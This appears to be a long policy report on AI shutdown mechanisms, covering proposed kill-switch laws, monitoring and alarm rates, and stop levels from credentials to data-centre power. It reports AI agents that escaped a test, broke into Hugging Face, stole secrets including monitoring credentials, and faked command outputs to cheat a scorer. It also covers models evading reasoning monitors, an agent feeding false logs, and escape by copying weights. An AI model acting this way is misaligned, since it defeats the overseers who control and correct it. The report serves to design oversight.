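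Perez's study of about 1,400 incidents gives some idea of what new laws could change. Two language models from different laboratories classified the cases independently, using a method Perez had fixed in advance. Where someone could have stopped a system but did not, the missing element in cases of informational, economic or societal harm was mostly legal authority or an institution to exercise it. In cases of physical harm or cases involving AI agents, it was mostly the technical means to stop the system.

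For infrastructure, this suggests that the AI Kill Switch Act's duty to build a working stop matters more than the Secretary's power to order one. But the evidence is indirect. The study probably understates how often people stop AI systems, because a system stopped before it does harm may never appear in a collection of incidents. The language models also had to judge whether a stop would have been possible, which is often hard even for an engineer with access to the system. Two models that agree may be making the same mistake.

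### Market and AI rules side by side

The table compares the American market-wide circuit breaker with the two main proposals for AI. The British column follows NC12, with the changes the Lords proposed.

| | Market-wide breaker | AI Kill Switch Act | British last-resort clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Fall in the S&P 500 since the last close | None; an official decides whether an incident has occurred | None; a minister judges the risk |
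| Limit | 7, 13 and 20 percent | 10 deaths or $100 million for one kind of incident; no number for the rest | Reasonable grounds to believe in a catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Nobody on the day; the rule is automatic | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of State |
| Speed | Almost immediate | No deadline for deciding | No deadline for deciding |
| Scope | All listed shares, with related futures and options | Anything from one account to a whole model | A data centre or a large-scale AI system |
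| Duration | At least 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | No limit | No limit |
| Restart | An auction finds a price | No condition | Incident report and steps to prevent a repeat |
| Cost of a false trip | Usually a short delay | Every customer may lose the model | Every service in the data centre may go down |

Most of the differences follow from the first row. A computer can apply a price limit at once, but an official who has to judge a risk needs time and evidence. Perez cites a June Axios headline that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down one of its models after the government demanded it. This is quick for a government order, but Knight Capital's faulty software did its damage in half that time, and the 90 minutes exclude the time officials took to decide.

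Market rules that act on a single firm or customer, such as brokers' credit limits, are a closer match for AI than the market-wide circuit breaker. An AI developer could cap the number of commands an agent may send to outside computers and automatically suspend the agent at the cap. A wrongful suspension would stop one customer's agent instead of everyone's, so the developer could set a fairly strict limit. The American bill would require the ability to suspend a single account, and CISA could build on this in its rules. Neither proposal requires an automatic limit.

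The last row matters most for infrastructure. If a minister shut down a data centre over a false alarm, hospitals and water companies that run software there could lose it, whether or not they used AI. An official who knows this may wait for more certainty while a dangerous system keeps running.

### Who should hold the power

The case for giving the power to a government is that a company earns money from the system it would have to stop. European trading rules address the same conflict of interest through independent risk control teams. Lord Clement-Jones, who proposed the British clause in the Lords, called it a "democratically accountable" last resort. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of American voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but the figure doesn't show which official they would trust with it.

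Supporters also argue that the power would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares it to the brakes that let a car go fast, since customers will trust an agent with more important work if someone can stop it. This is plausible for a stop that acts on one agent, but a customer who knows that a minister can withdraw the entire model indefinitely has a reason to trust it with less important work.

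Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That condition is reasonable for any developer, although Anthropic was defending its own products. The American bill partly meets the condition, with a list of incidents and a route to court, but it doesn't require the Secretary to publish the evidence for an order.

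The British government's main objection is that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. This is convincing for an attacker in another country, who does not need a British data centre, but less so for an agent that a British hospital or power company is using, because cutting off access in Britain would stop that agent. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, also wants the power for cases where someone uses British data centres to carry out an attack or develop superintelligent AI.

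In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reports a related complaint that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. During the June debate, the MP Chi Onwurah pointed to the American decision to withdraw foreigners' access to one of Anthropic's models. For a British operator, the greater risk may be a stop ordered in Washington, over which neither it nor the British government has any say. Smith (2026) criticises stronger British powers in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warning that the government's October clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

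A mandatory switch can create a security weakness. In the same debate, another MP recalled that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which might have let someone abroad disable the buses. A secure channel from a minister to every large data centre would be an obvious target for a hostile state. The British clause requires a secure channel, but the safest design would probably still have a person at the data centre confirm the order.

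Clement-Jones also proposed empowering the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect them and suspend those that failed, if their capabilities posed a material risk to essential services. Companies would then know the standards before anything went wrong, as traders know the limits before the market opens. But a model can pass an inspection and malfunction months later, so inspections would not replace an emergency power.

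Perez pays more attention to evidence in his own proposal. An official who gets every fact from the developer can hardly overrule it, so Perez would give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the relevant records. He would also require a working stop at each place where someone can halt an agent, and an emergency power over the infrastructure that agents run on. Such a system could divide decisions roughly as financial markets do. A plant's operator would switch off its own AI controller, a developer would suspend an account, and the government would step in when a company refused to act or when the problem involved several companies.

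### Breakers for markets of AI agents

The comparison with stock markets is closest when AI agents trade with each other. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, considers the possibility that many cooperating agents will develop very advanced abilities before any single system does. It proposes letting agents trade in controlled markets with safeguards that include tiered circuit breakers.

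In a hypothetical market, 10,000 agents hire each other to process data and normally agree 2,000 contracts a minute. At 6,000 contracts a minute, the software limits each agent to one new contract every five minutes. At 20,000, it pauses all new contracts for ten minutes. If a fault makes every contract lead to two more, the volume doubles each minute and passes the first threshold within two minutes, when it reaches 8,000. The per-agent limit then cuts the total to at most 2,000 contracts a minute, which gives the operator time to find the fault.

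This works because the market's operator can count contracts and every contract must pass through its software. The fault is also a feedback loop, like the chains of stop orders that CME's short pauses interrupt. An automatic rule could respond to it faster than any minister could, and triggering the rule by mistake would only delay some data processing.

The analogy weakens when the agents mean to do harm. Twenty agents planning an attack on a water works might need only a few dozen contracts, too few to show up in the total. Agents that know the limit could stay just below it, or rush to finish before a pause, as investors may rush to trade before a halt. They could also make their deals outside the market, on a message board like the one agents built in OpenAI's test, whereas share traders have no comparable way to avoid a market-wide halt.

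Pausing contracts between agents is also less safe than pausing share trades. An exchange either completes a trade or leaves it undone, but agents may split one physical job into several contracts. Suppose one agent has switched off a pump for maintenance and is about to hire another agent to start the spare. If the market pauses between the two steps, neither pump runs. A market in which agents control equipment would therefore need a rule that lets them finish linked tasks, or has them reverse the first step, before a pause takes effect.

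## What monitoring must detect, and how fast

Most AI agents don't work in a controlled market where the operator can count contracts, so their developers and customers have to recognise danger from less direct signs. OpenAI had such signs more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it did not stop the agents in time.

### Five signals

Readings from the controlled equipment, such as pressure, voltage or water level, are the most direct evidence that a plant is in danger. They have fixed units, and a limit on them works whatever causes the danger. But they change late: if an agent steals the password to a waterworks' control system, every reading stays normal until the agent uses the password. The sensors must also be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can alter a reading can hide the danger.

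Network traffic and the use of credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity) can reveal an intruder earlier. Before a break-in, attackers often run a port sweep, in which a program checks many computers for a way to connect. Security staff also run port sweeps to find weak spots, so the traffic alone does not reveal the purpose. An intruder using a stolen password looks like an employee. If many agents share one credential, as they did in OpenAI's research environment, it can be hard to tell which of them acted.

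An action log lists the commands an agent ran and their results. A monitor can use it to judge a whole sequence of steps, which matters for agents that work for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. For example, an agent might read a list of valves, look up the technicians' shifts and schedule a software update for 3 a.m. Each step is routine, but together they could be preparation for closing a valve when nobody is there to notice.

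Logs can be false. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in some of them, agents had deliberately made a command appear to return something it had not. The cases the investigators saw were easy to spot, and they did not see any agent succeed in editing the original transcripts afterwards.

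Logs can also be missing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's own report, describes an agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic was not monitoring the agent and found out only because of the deletion. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, in text called the chain of thought. A monitor that reads this text may discover a plan before the agent carries it out. After the July incident, investigators could tell from the chain of thought why agents had joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

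Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over what it writes than its predecessor and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, although it broke safety restrictions less often overall. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that just telling the model about a monitor can make it write disproportionately less. A utility that rents a model may also see only part of its reasoning. Anthropic's models, for example, have provided summaries of their reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4.

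Victims' reports are good evidence that something has gone wrong, but they usually come after the damage. Victims may also not know who attacked them, as in Hugging Face's case. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market, and an internal research model carried out most of the July attack.

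### Why there is no share index for AI danger

The S&P 500 is one public number, calculated the same way for everyone, but the signals from an AI system are scattered among its developer, customers and victims, and most are private. Their meaning also depends on the setting. A port sweep is part of the job for an agent in a hacking test, but it would be alarming at a waterworks.

The number of alarms depends on how much activity is checked. Anthropic's monitoring covers all of the model's reasoning in the most common agent setups, but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic and 0.02 percent of the rest. Suppose 1,000 requests a day would each raise an alarm if checked. Checking 25 percent of the traffic would raise about 250 alarms a day, and checking 0.2 percent would raise about 2, although the danger is the same.

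Developers could agree to use one monitor and read the same share of traffic, but the monitor's scores would still mean something different for each new model. A model that writes less when it has information about the monitor would score better without being safer. Traders can also react to a circuit breaker, but they can move the index only by buying or selling shares.

Physical readings come closest to providing an agreed threshold, but the right threshold differs from plant to plant. A national trigger for AI therefore can't work like the market-wide circuit breaker, though limits set for one kind of agent in one setting can still work.

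### The signs before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. Its dates and times let readers compare what the company could have noticed with what its staff did. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | The activity continues into June |
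| June 27 | A security tool detects a port sweep, and staff trace it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test does not need to stop |
| July 4–5 | An internal service fails, and staff find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it | Staff take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| July 7–8 | Agents get back online within a day of the tests resuming | OpenAI does not detect this |
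| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not detect this |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool detects unusual use of identities | Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably involved, and blocks the test from running |

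The monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and staff found the source. Monitoring had worked, but staff did not decide to stop the test. They may have thought that agents behaving like hackers was little reason to stop a hacking test, but stopping it would only have delayed some research. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

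Important information also did not reach the people in charge. When the internal service failed in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, but agents soon found another way to get online.

Much can happen while people investigate an alert. After the one on July 19, staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the next alert.

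The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarizes a Reuters report that cites people familiar with OpenAI's procedures. They said the company did not monitor its test systems by default, and the tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reports contained several inaccuracies but did not give examples.

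### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the paged teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive", OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Responders have to start this pause themselves, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, and OpenAI's technical report supports that account. OpenAI was still building a system that would end a test automatically if the people it paged did not respond. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the report, instead says that unresolved problems will automatically pause the work.

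The rule therefore allows 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 minutes for them to decide. If OpenAI had met both limits on July 19, staff would have decided to pause by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the secrets. But the first 30 minutes begin only when the monitor flags the activity. If the monitor takes six hours to flag an attack, the rule allows up to seven hours before anyone decides to pause.

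The rule also makes stopping the default. On June 27, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it unless they could show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because the agents' activity was real. The rule would have helped only if the monitor had rated the alert severe enough to page staff.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about their attempts to cheat. But the company made the claim after studying the incident, and a monitor built with that knowledge may do worse against an unfamiliar attack. METR and Redwood Research did not check the claim. Their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, and Greenblatt writes that they had not seen OpenAI's report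 before it came out. The page would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and OpenAI had already received a warning two weeks before the breach.

### How much monitors catch

Developers test their monitors with simulated attacks. Anthropic described 40 such attacks in a report on the risks of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, and tested its monitoring ten times against each one. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only 8 every time.

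The monitoring must have caught each of the remaining 12 attacks between one and nine times, so it caught between 23 and 47 percent over all 400 trials. If each trial had been an independent coin toss, the monitoring would have missed an attack ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attacks, but it did so with 20 of the 40. Running the same monitor again adds little protection against attacks it consistently misses.

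OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. It replayed a small set of cases in which a long-running model had misbehaved, and reported that new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. It gave no rate in that account. For Astra, Forkast reports that a monitor reading only the written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of cases when the model had instructions to evade oversight. This second-hand figure comes from a deliberately difficult test, so it does not measure the catch rate in normal use.

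A catch rate also doesn't cover activity that the monitor never reads. A monitor that recognises 90 percent of the dangerous requests it reads, but reads only 0.2 percent of the traffic, catches 0.18 percent of all dangerous requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2 percent.

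Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology in all traffic from the outside workers who rate its models' answers. It also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so the lack of alarms was no evidence that this traffic was safe. About 133 million exchanges passed through in this period. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

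### Ten dangerous runs in a million

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that a developer's customers start a million agent runs a day and 10 of them are dangerous. A monitor catches 90 percent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

*10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms*

*999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms*

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is genuine. If each alarm takes 10 minutes to check, the developer needs 21 people working eight hours a day, and they will spend almost all their time on harmless runs. After a few hundred false alarms, a tired reviewer could easily dismiss a genuine one.

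A second check can cut the number sharply. Suppose that it examines only the runs that the monitor has flagged, recognises 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the monitor's, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. The table also shows what happens if the second check shares half of the monitor's false alarms, perhaps because both misread the same kind of text:

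| | Monitor alone | With an independent check | With a check that shares half the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms a day | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| False alarms a day | 1,000 | 10 | 505 |
| Genuine share of alarms | 0.9% | 45% | 1.6% |
| Dangerous runs missed | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Hours of human review | 168 | 3 | 86 |

The second check almost doubles the number of dangerous runs that get through, because it wrongly clears some that the monitor had caught. As with a plant's sensors, most of the benefit depends on the two checks failing for different reasons, so a check of network traffic would probably help more than a second model reading the same reasoning.

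OpenAI and Anthropic both monitor in several stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output. The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. Anthropic's second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week for people to review.

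Wrongly pausing a thousand runs a day would annoy 0.1 percent of customers. If each of those false alarms stopped the whole model instead, the service would hardly ever be available. A trigger accurate enough for suspending one agent can therefore produce too many false alarms to be used for switching off a frontier model.

The balance also changes where danger is common. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, which had internet access and reduced safeguards. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real targets. The monitor in the example would flag about 9 of those 10 runs and probably none of the other 112. Nearly every alarm would be genuine, and a false one would only delay a test. Developers should therefore stop hacking tests on much weaker evidence than they would need to stop a customer's work.

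### When people have time to decide

Whether a person can make the decision depends on the time to harm:

| Time to harm | Example | Suitable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A short circuit on a power line | A relay with a fixed setting |
| Seconds | Faulty trading software | An automatic limit on orders |
| Minutes | A reactor that slowly overheats | An alarm for the operator, with an automatic shutdown at a higher limit |
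| Hours | An agent spreading through a company's network | An automatic hold on the agent until a person has reviewed it |
| Weeks | An intruder quietly collecting passwords | People who can compare signs from many days |

On a 60 Hz grid, one cycle lasts about 17 milliseconds, so if a line has to disconnect within three cycles, it must do so within 50 milliseconds. Most people would be too slow to intervene, since they need about a quarter of a second to react to a light. An AI monitor that takes one second to analyse a controller's output would also be too slow.

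An attack by AI agents may leave only a little more time. At Hugging Face, agents went from running code on one part of the system to administrator-level access across several computer clusters in under 13 hours. The Decoder cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, an average of nearly five a minute. At that pace, agents would take almost 150 more actions during a 30-minute decision, and a single action might be enough to delete a database or open a valve.

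For attacks that unfold over minutes or hours, an automatic hold followed by a human decision is better than either alone. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model, for example, can pause a session and alert the user, who examines it and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The agent does no further damage while the user decides, and a false alarm usually causes only a delay. But a user who wants the job finished may stop reading the warnings and always click to continue, especially if most are false. In a plant, someone other than the person waiting for the result should therefore decide whether the model continues.

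People have enough time to decide how to respond to a slow intrusion, but they may not notice it. In April 2026, contractors at outside companies obtained a key that gave them access to several of Anthropic's models, including a restricted one. They could reach that model for about two weeks, but Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. A faster switch would have made almost no difference, but a daily check of who was using the key might have ended the access much sooner.

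Detecting a slow intrusion also requires records that go back far enough. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it has caught some attacks only by comparing many requests over time. Even 30 days can be too short. When agents first broke into Hugging Face on July 11, a 30-day record would have gone back only to June 11 and missed the signs from late May. Keeping records longer increases the risk to customers' privacy, so a utility might keep full transcripts briefly and a list of logins and alerts for a year.

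### What a usable trigger needs

- **A signal the agent cannot alter.** The sensors, logs and monitoring credentials must be out of its reach.
- **A separate identity for each agent.** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends this, along with short-lived credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An alarm can then lead to one agent instead of everyone who shares its password.
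- **Full coverage of agents that can do serious harm.** This includes agents in tests and on internal systems. Sampling is adequate only where a single missed action would do little damage.
- **A limit chosen in advance.** The operator should state how many false and missed trips it will accept, and measure both with simulated attacks that go through every stage, including human review.
- **A second check based on a different signal.** A physical reading or a record of network traffic can expose a problem that does not appear in the model's reasoning.
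- **A named person with the authority to stop the system.** That person must be reachable at any hour, and the system should pause automatically if nobody responds.
- **An alarm for the monitor itself.** The operator can send a harmless test signal every day and treat a missing alert as a fault.
- **Enough time.** The stop must beat the time to harm even on a slow day. Otherwise the operator needs an automatic stop or tighter limits on what the agent may do.

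## Where an AI system can be stopped, from one credential to the power supply

A stop can act on anything from a single command in an AI system to the whole building that houses it. Feldgoise and colleagues sort the options into levels. Each level has an owner who has the technical means to carry out a stop and is often not the company that made the AI. The owner can usually choose between a narrow stop and a broad one. A network operator, for example, can block one address or cut the connections between many.

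*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges the options in six steps, from monitoring to cutting off the electricity, which it puts last because it is the least precise and most costly. The table divides the steps after monitoring more finely. Its times are rough and assume that someone has prepared the switch and already decided to use it.

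| Level | Who controls it | Time to act | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action or tool | The agent's operator | Under a second | Usually nothing |
| Credentials | The owner of the system they open | Seconds to minutes | Anyone sharing the credential |
| User account | The model's provider | Seconds to minutes | The customer's other work with the model |
| Model service | The developer or a cloud company | Minutes to hours | Every customer's work with the model |
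| Network connection | The data centre and internet companies | Minutes for one address, far longer for every path | Everything that shares the connection |
| Chips | The data centre's operator or a cloud company | Seconds to minutes | Other work on the same chips |
| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Every service in the building |
| Electricity supply | The utility or grid operator | Seconds to open a switch, far longer to get an order | Possibly nothing, if backup power takes over |

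Feldgoise and colleagues also ask how anyone will verify that a stop has worked. An agent with a second account could keep operating after the first is suspended, so the victim's own records may be better evidence than a message from the provider.

### One action, one credential, one account

An agent's operator can put a program between the agent and its tools to check each request. Suppose a water company's agent can read pump data, write maintenance orders and change pump settings. If it starts choosing strange settings, the program can block those changes while the agent continues to write maintenance orders. This fails if the agent can change the settings another way, such as through a command line.

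The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with American, British and other agencies, tries to avoid the problem by recommending that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and use agents only for low-risk tasks. A company that followed this advice would not let the agent change pump settings.

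The owner of a system can cancel the credentials that open it, usually within minutes. Cancelling a shared password also locks out the staff who use it. Changing a password may not end a session that is already open. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore advises organisations to consider logged-in sessions, as well as keys and access grants, when they work out how much damage an agent could do.

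Credentials that nobody knows about are harder to cancel. Colgan and colleagues imagine a commercial hacking agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials as it goes, so nobody has a complete list of what to cancel. Short-lived credentials help because a key that expires after 15 minutes stops working even if nobody knows about it, unless the agent can renew it.

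The model's provider can also suspend the customer's account. That stops all the customer's agents on that service at once, including harmless ones, but an attacker may have other accounts ready or have stolen some from other customers.

### Throttling

An agent that takes 100 actions a minute leaves a reviewer 0.6 seconds for each. If its operator limits it to 5 actions a minute, the reviewer has 12 seconds, which is enough to read and refuse a short command but not to understand a long program. The limit also reduces how much the agent does while people decide whether to stop it altogether. If they take 30 minutes, it will take 150 actions instead of 3,000.

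A false alarm does less harm when operators throttle an agent than when they stop it. A one-hour job takes up to twenty hours, but the agent still finishes it. Operators can therefore throttle an agent on weaker evidence than they would need to stop it, which is a good reason for the AI Kill Switch Act to list throttling among its graduated measures.

The operator should apply the rate limit to commands where they reach the outside system, because an agent might use one action to start a program that sends 1,000 commands. The limit should cover all of a customer's agents together, since twenty agents at 5 actions a minute each add up to 100 actions a minute. A single command can delete a database, so the most dangerous commands need individual approval however slowly they arrive.

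### The model service and the network

A developer can withdraw a model from all users. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, as Axios points out, so the developer has to stop the model on all of its own servers, and any cloud companies that offer the model have to do the same. OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the delay of finding someone to give the order.

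An organisation that uses an agent can stop it without waiting for the developer. An agent usually consists of a model that chooses steps, often running on another company's computers, and a program that carries them out. If the organisation cuts the connection between the two, the program receives no further instructions.

The NCSC's advice of August 20, 2026, says organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the model's infrastructure. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes this as an emergency ability to "pull the plug". The NCSC also recommends running the agent's program, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible, which should make it easier to disconnect one of them. Formal guidance is to replace this interim advice.

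The organisation also has to stop any programs that the agent has already started, because they can go on running without the model.

Forcing somebody else's agent off the internet is much harder. Colgan and colleagues explain that officials would have to reach the companies that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet, and the building's operator. If a data centre has four internet connections and three of the providers comply within ten minutes, the agent can still use the fourth. The white paper describes the legal powers for compelling these companies as ill-suited, untested or both.

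### Chips and data centres

An operator who wants to disconnect only the chips that run an agent has to know which chips those are, and they may change from minute to minute. Cloud software often treats a disconnected server as a failure and moves its work to another server, so it may restart the agent within minutes unless the operator also cancels the job.

Shutting down the whole data centre avoids that problem if the agent runs nowhere else. In a colocation centre, where many companies rent space for their own servers, a shutdown also stops all the other tenants' services. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down AI systems that remain inside data centres is relatively straightforward technically. Colgan and colleagues are less optimistic because the operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised.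 A court order could overcome a refusal, but it would take time.

### Cutting off the electricity

Colgan and colleagues argue that if the US government concluded today that an AI system had escaped its deployer's control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut off its power quickly enough. Their argument concerns moderately dangerous systems on hardware that someone can identify. In a national catastrophe, officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

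The hacking agent described earlier is their example of such a system. A mid-sized firm built it on a licensed frontier model and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the finished agent. The agent also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

If the companies do not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts to force a shutdown. They would first have to find the hardware. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the places that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Officials would also need a law authorizing the order and an institution able to carry it out. Utilities sometimes disconnect customers to protect the grid, but rules written for power shortages don't obviously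 cover a customer whose software is dangerous.

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act is a partial exception, because it would require large developers to have a working way to stop their systems. But the firm in the example might earn too little for the bill to cover it, and the developer's switch would not reach the agent.

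Even a lawful order to cut a data centre's grid power might not stop the AI, because batteries take over as soon as the grid fails and generators can then supply power for much longer. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running without the grid. If a data centre has fuel for 48 hours, the AI would keep running for that long after a power cut, or longer if more fuel arrived.

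Generators can keep an AI system running for a time after its grid connection is cut. To stop it sooner, someone would have to turn them off, and an operator willing to do that could shut down the servers instead. Cutting the connection is therefore slow to work if the operator refuses to cooperate, and largely unnecessary otherwise.

### What happens to the grid

Suddenly disconnecting data centres can disturb the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia prompted about 70 data centres to switch to backup power, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger alchristie quotes in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Incident Review* that all of the roughly 1,500 megawatts of lost demand came from data centres.

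The data centres' own protective equipment took them off the grid in response to the disturbance, without an order from anyone. It followed a rule that Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, describes as "3 strikes you're out", tolerating two voltage dips but switching to backup power after the third. Power Magazine explains that operators choose cautious settings because switching to batteries costs nothing, while losing a rack of servers is very expensive. Because companies then copied the same designs from site to site, many centres now react together.

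The loss of demand raised the grid's frequency, and the voltage also rose because less power was flowing through the lines. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* reports that planners had prepared for suddenly losing large power plants, but not so much demand at once. The regional grid operator, PJM, quickly reduced the supply. Mike Bryson, a senior PJM official, said the event had caused concern but no emergency. He worried about what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts disappeared.

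On July 22, 2026, PJM's grid lost 3,800 megawatts of demand when equipment on a high-voltage line in Virginia failed and data centres again switched themselves to backup power. It was the largest such loss in PJM's history, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* describes about ten minutes of flickering electricity from Chicago to Boston and Miami. Operators stabilised the grid within minutes, and there was no widespread blackout. PJM is now considering standards that would require data centres to stay connected through short disturbances.

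An order to cut off a group of data centres would remove demand in the same way, but operators could prepare for it. They could disconnect five 300-megawatt centres one at a time, ten minutes apart, and reduce generation after each step. The last centre would lose grid power 40 minutes after the first, which may be too late if the AI is in that building. The record loss of 2026 caused no blackout, so backup generators are probably a stronger objection to cutting the power than the risk to the grid is.

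### Copies and openly published weights

All these switches act on particular accounts, machines or buildings. A copy of the model on somebody else's hardware doesn't depend on the developer, so it will keep running even if the developer shuts down its own service.

A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy a terabyte of model weights in about 13 minutes. Running such a large model requires expensive hardware, but a single well-equipped server may be enough. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order.

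A copy can also be legal. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and modify. They can stop offering the download, but they can't delete the copies that people already have. Users can also remove a model's safety training. Barnett and colleagues warn that once malicious actors or the public have the weights of a powerful model, preventing its use becomes very hard. They recommend stronger security for weights and limits on the open release of high-risk models, both of which have to be in place before the weights spread.

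If copies of an AI system were running on personal computers around the world, authorities might be unable to find them all. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme responses: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue system. Barnett and colleagues also list shutting down parts of the power grid, but do not know whether any such measure would be technically feasible. An electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown or a grid shutdown could cause much of the damage to infrastructure that the stop was meant to prevent.

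### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers want to build the switch into the chips, so that it would also stop copies of a system outside the developer's control. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip works only if it has a valid digital licence for a certain amount of computing. The chip counts its calculations and stops when the allowance runs out, even without an internet connection. An authority can stop the chip permanently by refusing to issue another licence.

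A chip that performs 10^15 calculations a second would use up a licence for 10^21 calculations in a million seconds, or almost 12 days, so refusing to renew the licence could take that long to stop the chip. A licence for one hour of computation would allow a much faster stop, but the chip would need 24 licences a day, and a failure at the licensing authority could shut down hospitals and power companies along with the dangerous AI.

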